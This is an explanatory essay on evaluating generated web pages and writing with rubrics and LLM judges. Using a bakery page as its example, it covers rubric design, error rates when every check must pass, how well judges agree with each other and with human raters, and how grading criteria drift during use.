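Suppose the bakery's rubric has eight checks: enough text contrast, opening hours visible without scrolling, a working order button, a photograph of the bakery's own bread, consistent spacing, headings in a clear order, at most two typefaces, and no purple gradients. The generator produces a page with a centred photograph, the heading "Freshly baked every day" and three equal boxes underneath. The page passes all eight checks, but visitors forget it within minutes.

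Sibley describes a similar case, a painting that has bright colours and other features of energetic work but is not energetic. It may simply lack character, without being chaotic or garish. By Sadler's test, the dull page shows that the eight checks leave out something that matters.

It is hard to write a ninth criterion that would catch the dullness of the bakery's page. "The page includes something specific to this bakery" is easy to verify, but the generator can satisfy it by adding a sentence about the founder's grandmother, and the page will be just as dull. A criterion that says "The page is not dull" identifies the fault correctly but doesn't help the judge find it.

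A defender of rubrics can reply that nobody should expect a rubric to guarantee quality. The eight checks have already excluded pages with unreadable text or dead buttons, so the next round can concentrate on something else. In Sibley's account of criticism, critics cannot prove that a painting is lively, but they can help other people see that it is by pointing to particular lines and colours, making comparisons, or asking how flat it would look with a lighter yellow. A rubric can also direct a judge's attention in this way. For this page, the answer to "Which part of this page could not appear on another bakery's site?" is "only the photograph". The generator can act on that answer even though the question does not define dullness.

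The reply seems right and is compatible with everything Sibley says about sufficient conditions. But it means a team should read "all checks passed" as "no known faults", not "good". Choosing among the pages without known faults is a separate step, for which the team could use a pairwise comparison or ask a person.

### Choosing the form of a rubric

A rubric's author can ask for an overall score, separate scores or both. An overall score can account for unlisted strengths and interactions between criteria, but a 6 out of 10 doesn't identify what the generator should change. Separate scores locate the faults but introduce the distortions that Sadler describes. Asking for both takes little extra work, and a large gap between the overall score and the total calculated from the separate scores suggests that the criteria are incomplete.

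Separating a vague quality into parts can also show that people were using one word for several things. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) does this for redundancy on websites, measuring how much a page repeats, how much extra work this causes in normal use, and how much of the repetition remains useful when something fails. A single score for clutter would not show the difference between an extra confirmation step and a second route to the order form. The confirmation step adds work but gives the user no other way to finish the task. The second route can save a sale if the main button breaks, provided that the same fault doesn't disable both.

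The next decision is whether to score each criterion on a scale or with a pass-or-fail check. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool whose rubrics have three to six levels for each criterion and describe every level. Users can ask why their text received its level, why not a higher one, and how to revise it to get there. Without such descriptions, a judge has to supply its own definition of a 3. Checks avoid this problem but don't record differences of degree, so slightly uneven spacing and complete disorder both fail "spacing is consistent".

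Weights then turn the separate levels into a total. In an example from Bai and colleagues, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text scores 3, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-level scale:

$$\frac{25 \times 3 + 20 \times 2 + 30 \times 3 + 25 \times 3}{5} = 56$$

The tool presents the total as a score from 0 to 100, but a text at the lowest of the five levels on every criterion still gets 20. With three levels it would get 33. Totals from rubrics with different numbers of levels are therefore not comparable, even when the weights are the same.

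Worked examples can convey what a rubric's descriptions leave out. Sibley observes that people learn aesthetic words from examples rather than rules, which is a good reason to show a judge some graded pages. A dull page that passes every check might be a more useful addition than another check. But the examples should vary in style, or the judge may learn to reward the style they share.

Bai and colleagues' tool also grades the rubric, using a rubric for rubrics. They tested the tool with 48 people revising texts and 36 people writing rubrics, and it improved the results more than a read-only rubric or ordinary written feedback from an LLM. An LLM judge scored the quality, and the researchers checked its scores against an expert-graded dataset and two human experts. These results suggest that help lets people write better-constructed rubrics, but a well-constructed rubric can still leave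 out what makes a page good.

The last choice is how to combine the scores, and Sadler describes three types of rule. A compensatory rule adds up weighted scores, as Anthropic's harness did for web pages. A conjunctive rule requires a minimum on every criterion, as the harness did for complete applications. A disjunctive rule accepts work that is good enough on any one criterion. For the bakery, it would make sense to require a working order form and readable text, then use a weighted total for everything else. A disjunctive rule might suit a search for the most striking design, but it would also accept a beautiful page with a broken order form.

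### When every check must pass

A rule that every check must pass is much stricter than it looks, because a judge can make a mistake on each one. If there are $n$ checks, each wrongly fails a share $e$ of good work, and the errors are independent, then the share of good work that passes is

$$(1 - e)^n$$

Suppose a page must pass ten checks, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of error on each. A good page then has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing them all, so the judge rejects about two in every five good pages.

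| Number of checks | Good work passed at 5% error | Good work passed at 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 27 | 25% | 76% |

The last row has the same number of checks as the contract for the level editor in Anthropic's game maker. For 95% of good work to pass ten checks, each check would have to wrongly reject only about 0.5% of it.

A judge's errors on different checks are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads a dark screenshot may wrongly fail contrast, spacing and headings together, which concentrates the mistakes on fewer pages. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good pages, the share of good pages that pass all ten can range from 50%, when no page fails more than one check, to 95%, when every check fails the same pages. A team can measure its own rate by running the whole rubric on pages that people have already approved.

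Allowing one failed check raises the share of good work that passes from 60% to 91%, but it lets through more bad work. Suppose a page has one real fault and the judge catches it 80% of the time. The share of such pages that pass rises from about 13% when every check must pass to 69% when one failure is allowed. It is safer to make a few reliable checks compulsory, such as the browser test of the order form, and to allow some failures among the checks that depend on judgement.

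Kong and Cao apply an all-must-pass rule to the judge instead of the page. Their system withholds automated scores unless at least 95% of the judge's outputs are in the right format, at least 90% of its citations match something on the page, and the judge always ranks versions with more repetition above versions with less. They tested two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, on 42 generated pages, and neither qualified. SmolVLM2 copied parts of its input instead of returning the requested format, so withholding its scores seems justified. The study did not compare the models' scores with human ratings, so it cannot show how often the rule would reject a useful judge.

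### Judges that agree on the qualities but not the winner

A judge that gives only an overall verdict still has to weigh qualities against each other. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) separated this weighing from the judge's perception of each quality.

Researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers to the same request from 17 public datasets and gave them to 21 judge models. The models had between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters and came from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Muse and Kimi families, so the results do not cover Claude, GPT or Gemini. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, in separate requests, the answer that had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and originality. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, which took 182.7 million requests.

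Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred answer A and eleven preferred answer B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave the same verdict on insight in both presentation orders found A more insightful.

The 85.9% figure excludes two small models that chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. With them included, agreement is 83.6%. The figure also counts a comparison only if both judges gave the same answer in both orders, which happened in about 22% of cases. Using only the first reading, agreement between the 19 judges when they chose different winners falls to 69.5%. Across all pairs, first-reading agreement is 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners, so the advantage of asking about attributes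 disappears. The judges agree on the clearer differences, but many of their other attribute verdicts are unstable.

Agreement on which answer had more of an attribute varied too. Among judges who chose different winners, it was 94.7% for humour, 92.1% for creativity, 81.9% for originality and 71.9% for clarity. The creativity figure covers only the 19% of comparisons in which both judges gave a stable answer. A judge can find one answer more creative and still prefer the other.

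Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs over which the models had disagreed. The people agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices but 92.8% of attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues chose pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, so these percentages do not describe people's judgements in general.

To estimate how much each attribute mattered to a judge, the researchers predicted its overall choices from its attribute verdicts:

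$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

Here $d$ is +1 if answer A has more of an attribute, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no stable verdict. Each $w$ is an attribute's weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Suppose $b$ is zero and two judges both find bakery page A more original and page B clearer. If one judge weights originality at 1.2 and clarity at 0.5, the total is 0.7 and page A has a 67% chance of winning. With the other judge's weights reversed, the chance is 33%. The judges tend to choose different winners even though they agree on which page is more original and which is clearer.

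Each judge's real weights were stable across different halves of the data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, for example, while Gemma-4-31B put following instructions above correctness. Even when two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

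Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to the preferred answers recorded in each dataset. They used three quarters of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the recorded preferences rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with unusually clear differences in style reduced the average gain from 5.49 points to 3.99.

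They also compared fitted weights with an ordinary rubric, using four judges and the six most influential attributes in each dataset. The rubric listed these attributes as criteria in the prompt, while the other method used fitted weights to combine the judge's separate verdicts on them. The table shows the percentage agreement with the recorded preferences.

| Judge | No rubric | Six criteria in the prompt | Same six with fitted weights |
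|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 66.83 | 68.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 68.14 | 70.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 73.33 | 73.26 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 68.07 | 70.69 |

Naming the criteria helped all four judges, but fitted weights helped three of them more. When clarity favours one page and originality the other, a list of criteria doesn't specify which matters more, so the judge uses its own priorities. The rubric improved Qwen3.5-4B's choices but moved its estimated weights slightly further from the target. The experiment's rubrics didn't include weights, so we don't know how well the judges would have followed weights written into the prompt. A team can avoid relying on the judge to apply weights by collecting a separate verdict on each criterion and weighting them in code.

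The weights still have to be chosen, and no single set suits every audience. Choosing the wordier answer matched the recorded preference 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. Some of the recorded preferences came from AI models or benchmark rules, so the 71.97% figure does not measure agreement with human taste. The data also consisted of written answers, not pages or games. A weighted sum cannot capture the interactions that Sadler describes. This may be why fine-tuning (training the judge further) on all the training data beat reweighting for three of the four judges. With only 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, reweighting did better for all four.

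### Expert ratings without criteria

Psychologists who study creativity have a well-established way to find out which works people value without writing criteria. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which counts a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) explain in *A Scattered CAT* that the technique rests on the idea that experts in a field share standards they have absorbed through experience and can apply without stating them.

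Researchers collect works made for the same or a similar task, and experts rate how creative each work is compared with the others. Each expert works alone, sees the works in a different random order, and receives no training or definition of creativity. When a task is new, the experts also rate qualities such as technical execution, so the researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something distinct. If the ratings are consistent enough, usually with a reliability of at least 0.70 out of 1, the researchers use them to place the works on a scale.

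Experts often reach that level of agreement. In Amabile's 1982 research on children's collages, reliability ranged from 0.73 for psychologists to 0.88 for art teachers. In a later study of more than 200 poems, ten poets reached 0.83. A group of 106 students reached 0.94, but this statistic rises with the number of raters, and groups of ten students reached only 0.53.

Reliability here describes the panel's combined rating, so it can be high even when individuals disagree a lot. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.83 for ten poets implies an average correlation of only about 0.33 between pairs of poets, and the students' 0.53 implies about 0.10. A judge model calibrated to one expert, as Anthropic's was to one engineer, therefore copies many preferences that other experts would not share.

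Who counts as an expert is less clear. Three experts and three novices were equally consistent when they rated fashion illustrations, and novices' film ratings correlated strongly with critics', although the critics gave lower scores. People with intermediate experience could stand in for experts on a writing task but not on a product design task. Studies have used between two and 134 judges, and Cseh and Jeffries conclude that researchers need to test and agree on clearer procedures.

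Consensual assessment cannot replace the reviewer in a revision loop. It ranks works only against others in the same set, so the best of ten dull bakery pages comes first even if it isn't fit to publish. The ratings also come without reasons, so they give the generator no guidance on what to change. Few teams could assemble a panel for each of 5 to 15 rounds.

A panel could be more useful before the loop starts. Several designers could rate bakery pages, and the team could use those ratings to fit the weights for its judge's separate verdicts, much as Cao and colleagues did with existing preferences. In their tests on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs. Rating 25 pages would yield 300 pairs, although pairs that share a page carry less information than independent ones. Neither study tried this combination. The designers would need to rate the pages before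 reading the rubric, or their ratings would partly reflect the criteria the team wants to test.

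## What agreement with people means and how it is measured

Designers asked to rate a team's bakery pages will often disagree, and then no judge can match all of them. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured how much professional designers disagree. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro built mobile app screens from 100 written descriptions. There were four screens per description, which made six pairs for each and 600 in total. Twenty designers with at least a year of professional experience judged every pair, choosing which screen was better and whether it was "better" or "much better", with no ties allowed.

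On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, and both Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were only about 0.25. When the strength of the preference also had to match, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to about 0.10. One reason is that the designers used the scale differently. One almost never answered "much better", while another gave that answer for 94% of the pairs.

Agreement also depended on the type of screen. Designers agreed on 72% of choices between forms, but on only 54% to 57% for login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms.

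Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. They mentioned many of the same concerns, such as a readable layout, an obvious main button, good contrast and a modern look, but they wanted different things. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in view. Some found light colours trustworthy, and others found dark ones premium. Some thought a large photograph added warmth, while others thought it got in the way of the task. These themes come from GPT-5, which sorted the explanations.

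The 62.4% figure is specific to this set of screens. Two strong models made all of them, and agreement would presumably have been higher if some had been obviously broken. The study also cannot separate differences in taste from inconsistency, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Peng and colleagues noticed that designers sometimes changed their minds while deciding.

### The human ceiling is not a maximum

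The human ceiling for these screens is 62.4%, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose 15 of the 20 designers prefer one screen. Two designers picked at random will agree about 61% of the time, but a judge that picks the majority's favourite will match 75% of the designers. The judge scores higher because it avoids the minority's choices, which doesn't require better taste than the designers have.

The 62.4% figure implies that a judge would have to give different answers to different people to match more than about 77% of these designers' individual choices.

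### Whose taste a reviewer should match

Peng and colleagues tried this with UIClip, a small model that scores how well designed a screenshot is. They trained a personal version for each of 20 designers on 360 of that designer's choices, and a single pooled version on the choices of all 20. The personal versions predicted their designers' remaining choices 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pooled version, which had 20 times as much data.

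The 2.7-point advantage is small, equal to about three of the 120 pairs in each designer's test. The pooled version also predicted the exact answer on the four-point scale more often (41.2% to 34.4%). However, when the researchers put eight similar examples in the prompt, four larger models also predicted a designer's choices slightly better from that designer's own examples than from pooled ones. GPT-5 scored 58.9% with personal examples, 57.6% with pooled examples and 57.7% with none.

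More data from other people therefore cannot fully replace data from the person whose taste matters. Who that is depends on the product. An assistant for one designer should learn that designer's preferences. The bakery's page should suit its customers, who may disagree with the owner or professional designers.

A majority vote works well when most people agree. If the designers split ten to ten on a pair, there is no majority preference to learn, and a team would do better to record the split than to train a judge on an arbitrarily chosen winner.

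### When several judges agree

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Agreement among several LLM judges can replace them only if three things are true. The judges must agree about individual outputs. They must agree because of the quality of the work, not because of something else they have in common. And the quality they respond to must be the one people care about.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) provides evidence on the first two conditions. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored writing by 32 models on 100 tasks at 11 randomness settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But their scores for individual outputs had an average correlation of only 0.72, or 0.67 on a stricter measure that also penalises a judge for consistently scoring higher than the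 others.

This gap, which Song and colleagues call a paradox, is roughly what one would expect. Averaging 100 scores removes most of the random error, and the models were easy to tell apart, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. The gap still matters for a reviewer agent because it grades one draft at a time. A high correlation between model rankings doesn't show that the reviewer can tell whether the fourth version of a page is better than the third.

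The judges also agreed less about the output of better models. Their average correlation was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, and 0.89 for one of the models without instruction training. Part of the difference may arise because good outputs resemble each other more, which lowers the correlation. Either way, the lower agreement matters for a revision loop, which spends much of its time comparing drafts that are all fairly good.

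To find out where the agreement came from, the researchers varied the rubrics for two of the writing models. The average correlation was 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric, and 0.62 when all three wrote their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity). The increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the higher figure, which is why Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to the rubric's structure.

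Agreement between judges who share a rubric is still real agreement. Two teachers who mark essays by different criteria will disagree, and one purpose of a rubric is to prevent this. But three judges who use the same headings can't provide independent evidence that the headings are right.

One task shows how judges can share a mistake. A model wrote an investor pitch, set after 2021, for an education company in China. The pitch predicted rapid growth from after-school tutoring, which China had banned companies from offering for profit in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. When the judges had to write down what they knew about the subject before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The researchers selected this example and collected no human ratings, so it doesn't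 show how common such mistakes are.

### A three-way comparison

The third condition can only be tested against people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer. Five LLM judges scored the same answers: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

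The researchers calculated the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. The last column of the table shows the judge–person average divided by the person–person average.

| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
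| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other exactly as well as the people did, at about 0.36, but a judge agreed with a person at only 0.21. If the judges and the people were responding to the same quality with similar amounts of error, that figure would also be about 0.36. The judges must therefore share something that the people don't, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they are as reliable as human raters.

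The judges come much closer to people on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues call the other two rubrics subjective. That label is a little odd for hallucinations, since whether an answer contains invented facts is a factual question, but the human raters did not agree much about them either.

This study is only indirect evidence about design or fiction. It has one verifiable rubric, and the judges are older models. The average correlation between judges also exceeded the average correlation between judges and people by very different amounts across languages, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

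### Using the same reference for judges and people

A common mistake in such comparisons is to correlate the judge with the average of several people, and each person with one other person. An average is an easier target because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. If a judge has a correlation of $r$ with each rater, and the raters have a correlation of $c$ with each other, the judge's correlation with the average of $k$ raters is

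$$R = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}}}$$

provided that the raters' scores are equally spread out. For task quality, $r$ is 0.418 and $c$ is 0.474, so the correlation with the average of three raters is 0.519. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the same figure. It is higher than the 0.474 between two people, so a careless comparison would suggest that the judges had outperformed the human raters, although nothing about the judges had changed.

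The fair method is to leave out one person and compare both that person's scores and the judge's with the average of the remaining two people's scores. On task quality, the average judge has a correlation of about 0.49, a little below the person's 0.55. The best of the five judges did slightly better than the person.

### Why a larger panel can repeat the same error

A judge's score can be thought of as the quality people see, plus a preference that the judges share, plus the judge's own random error. Averaging several judges' scores reduces only the random error. If every judge gives bakery pages an extra point for a large photograph at the top, the average of ten judges' scores will still include that extra point.

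Mukherjee and colleagues tested panels of up to five judges against the average of two people. They report the results as angles, which the table converts back into correlations. The last column, which is not from the study, uses the formula above to estimate how well five people would do.

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | One person | Five people (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
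| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Panels of LLM judges clearly help. Five judges together did better than one person on task quality and closed most of the gap with one person on the other two rubrics. But a panel of five should be compared with five people, and the judges do much worse than five people on all three rubrics.

The researchers also project that no number of judges like these would match one person on the two subjective rubrics, but the data don't establish this. The projection assumes that each added judge improves the panel about 0.6 times as much as the one before. Under the formula, which closely fits the results for hallucinations, the improvement would tail off more slowly, and about eight judges would match one person. The shared preference limits how good a panel can become, but the exact limit is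 uncertain.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In a second dataset, of answers to health questions, the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores each had judges from two different companies. Mixed panels are also commonly used to counter self-preference, a separate problem.

Human-rated examples may help more than extra judges. On the health questions, three open models had an average correlation of only 0.08 with the human ratings. One of them reached 0.18 after further training and with human-rated examples in its prompt, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.12. All of these correlations are low, and they can't be compared with how well the raters agreed with each other because the dataset merged their ratings into one score.

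### Can judges be trusted without human ratings?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, argue that in some areas LLM judges have to be validated without using human ratings as the standard. They used LLM judges to score emotional-support conversations by 49 models. They consider human ratings too unstable because raters agree with each other only at about 0.45. They rely instead on other evidence, including that judges from five model families rank the models similarly.

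But as with the panels of poets, low agreement between individuals doesn't rule out a useful human standard. With a correlation of 0.45 between raters, the average of ten raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.89. That average could still hide real differences between groups, which is a reason to report the groups separately rather than leave people out.

Huang and colleagues also have some evidence that is better than agreement. They tested the judges on artificial models designed to behave in known ways, and 13 of 16 predictions about the rankings were correct. A team can run a similar test by adding a specific fault to a good page and checking whether the judge's score falls. This test can show that a judge detects a known fault, but not that it weighs the fault as people would. On real conversations, the judges' correlation with human ratings was about 0.40, or only 0.15 on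 a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't replace a human trial with the same rubric.

### When a judge may replace a person

In other studies, some LLM judges have agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, as GPT-4 did for chat answers in 2023. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues report a similar result for partly creative work in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). They had 162 people use AI models to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results. People also rated a sample of them, and GPT-5's scores correlated with these ratings about as strongly as the ratings correlated with each other.

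The same experiment shows that human ratings can be misleading too. The researchers told some participants that they were using a stronger or weaker model than they were. Those who expected a strong model rated it as more intelligent, and the gap in ratings narrowed but did not disappear after three tasks. The description had no effect on the quality of what participants made. A team that collects ratings for an anchor set should therefore hide from raters which model or round produced each page.

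"About as well as people" is also too vague to base a decision on. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical rule for deciding when an LLM may replace a human rater. The rule needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated.

Suppose three designers, including Ana, each decide whether 100 bakery pages are good enough to publish. The test compares both Ana and the judge with the other two designers, page by page. If the judge matches them at least as well as Ana does on 80 pages, and Ana matches them at least as well as the judge does on 85, the judge is 5 percentage points behind Ana. Ties count for both, so the two numbers add up to more than 100.

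Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test lets it fall slightly short. Calderon and colleagues allow 20 points when the people are experts, 15 when they are skilled raters and 10 when they are crowd workers. In this example, the standard error of the difference is about 5.9 points, so the test statistic with an allowance of 20 is

$$t = \frac{0.05 - 0.20}{0.059} \approx -2.5$$

This is strong enough evidence that the judge is less than 20 points behind, so the judge "wins" against Ana. With an allowance of 10 points, $t$ would be only about −0.8 and the judge would not win. The test repeats the comparison for the other two designers and corrects for making three comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

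A pass therefore means that the judge is an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, not necessarily that it is as good as an expert. The size of the allowance can determine whether the judge passes, so a team should choose it before looking at the data.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt, but none passed on the tenth, a set of chat comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues had used in 2023. Adding four rated examples to the prompt let two models pass on a dataset of summaries where all six had failed without them. When rating images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but struggled with shape, so a team should test each criterion in its rubric separately.

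A judge can fail the test without being worse than people, because when the human raters are inconsistent, it is hard to show that anyone is closer to them. A judge can also pass because a team compared it with careless raters, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the raters agreed with each other.

### Newer judges and a looser requirement

The original test needs the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human ratings of each item, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one rating with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random samples of items. The judge passes if the replacement very probably increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%.

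In November 2026, Omar and colleagues reported results for 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With one standard prompt, judges passed in 35% of the 201 judge-dataset combinations tested. With the best of up to five prompts for each, they passed in 47%, although choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates this figure somewhat. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The table gives some of the alpha values for the standard prompt.

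| What people rated | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Moral judgements of anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Preferred AI answers | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| AI-generated images | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic speech | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For summaries, moral judgements and preferred answers, adding Gemini made the panel more consistent than adding another person. This is the strongest evidence here in favour of LLM judges, and it covers some subjective tasks. It is also consistent with results on the one dataset with known correct answers, a set of labelled photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that matched or beat people's accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

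No judge passed on persuasion or loneliness, even though people agreed very closely with one another about loneliness. So high human agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will do well.

People barely agreed with each other about images and speech, so there was little shared opinion to compare a judge with. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that.

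### Why the results differ

The favourable and unfavourable studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues' rule can be applied roughly to the Indian-language data by using correlations in place of alpha and ignoring sampling error. If an average judge replaced one of three people, the panel's agreement would be 0.44 on task quality (minimum 0.42), 0.28 on hallucinations (minimum 0.30) and 0.26 on linguistic acceptability (minimum 0.29). The judges would pass only on task quality, the verifiable rubric, which is also what Mukherjee and colleagues concluded.

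By the same calculation, GPT-5 might qualify as a substitute for one of three designers even though it predicts that designer's choices only about 8 percentage points better than a coin toss. Without examples, it matched an individual designer 57.7% of the time, a kappa of about 0.15. Replacing one designer with GPT-5 would lower the panel's agreement from about 0.25 to 0.19, and the rule would allow a drop to 0.17.

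Studies also differ in whether they compare averages or single outputs. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models explain in one sentence what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the sentences, and people rated 60 of them. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between models but often differed from people's on individual excerpts, especially when the meaning was not literal. The researchers recommend using such a judge to rule out weak models, but not to replace human raters.

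Newer judges probably account for some of the better results, but GPT-5.5's low correlation on the health questions suggests that newer models don't agree well with people on every task. A team therefore needs to test its judge on its own task. In Omar and colleagues' data, about 100 items were often enough for this.

A judge can agree well with raters overall but poorly with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed the test when they were compared with all the raters together. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups based on age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 all failed among Latinx raters.

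## How a grading standard shifts during use

Comparing an LLM judge with human raters shows only how it grades at the time of the comparison. Its standard can shift later because the people in charge change their criteria, the judge model changes, or the rubric is rewritten, often by another model. All three are forms of rubric drift. They can produce the same change in scores, such as a bakery page dropping from 7 to 5 in a month, but they require different remedies.

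### People change their criteria as they grade

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for LLM outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the developer edits them and marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks. Nine people who build LLM products used it for up to 40 minutes each. Most graded lists GPT-3.5 Turbo had made of up to three well-known people, companies or other named things in a tweet.

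Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they met an unexpected kind of fault, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant had a rule against hashtags, but became unsure what it should forbid after noticing that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

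Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. Two participants graded some outputs before writing any criteria. They found this useful, but still changed their criteria as they graded more. The researchers doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and another model will produce different ones. The study did not test this argument, because nobody graded for long enough.

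*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared grading criteria written before seeing any outputs with the same criteria revised afterwards. Ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten people who had used such services, and five LLMs wrote criteria for answers to requests about nutrition or algebra. They wrote the first set from the request alone, then revised it after reading three answers. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they added an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

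Some of the new criteria corrected real faults. One answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, and a dietitian added a criterion that answers should include neither. Other criteria copied what an answer already did. One answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then required answers to give that verdict "right away". The criteria from experts, service users and LLMs became more alike at this stage, because all three groups were writing about features of the answers in front of them. The LLMs (GPT-4 and other models from 2024 or earlier) did not add criteria for things missing from the answers.

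### When a changed criterion is an improvement

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting (learning the peculiarities of a few examples instead of the general rule). Neither they nor Shankar and colleagues measured which changes improved the criteria, so that is a matter of judgement.

A reasonable test of a change to the standard is whether the grader's reason for it would have been just as good before seeing the output. If a bakery page hides its allergen information and the owner adds a check for it, the owner has learned something, because customers needed that information all along. If a designer stops minding three equal boxes under a centred photograph after seeing them on twenty pages, the designer has probably just got used to the generator's usual layout, since nothing about the bakery or its customers has changed.

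Relaxing the proper-noun rule from "all" to "most" is an error if the extracted names feed a database that breaks on anything but proper nouns. If a person reads them, the original rule may have been too strict. A team could also show the changed criterion, with some work from a different generator, to someone who hasn't seen the first batch. If the criterion makes sense only for the first generator's work, it is probably overfitted.

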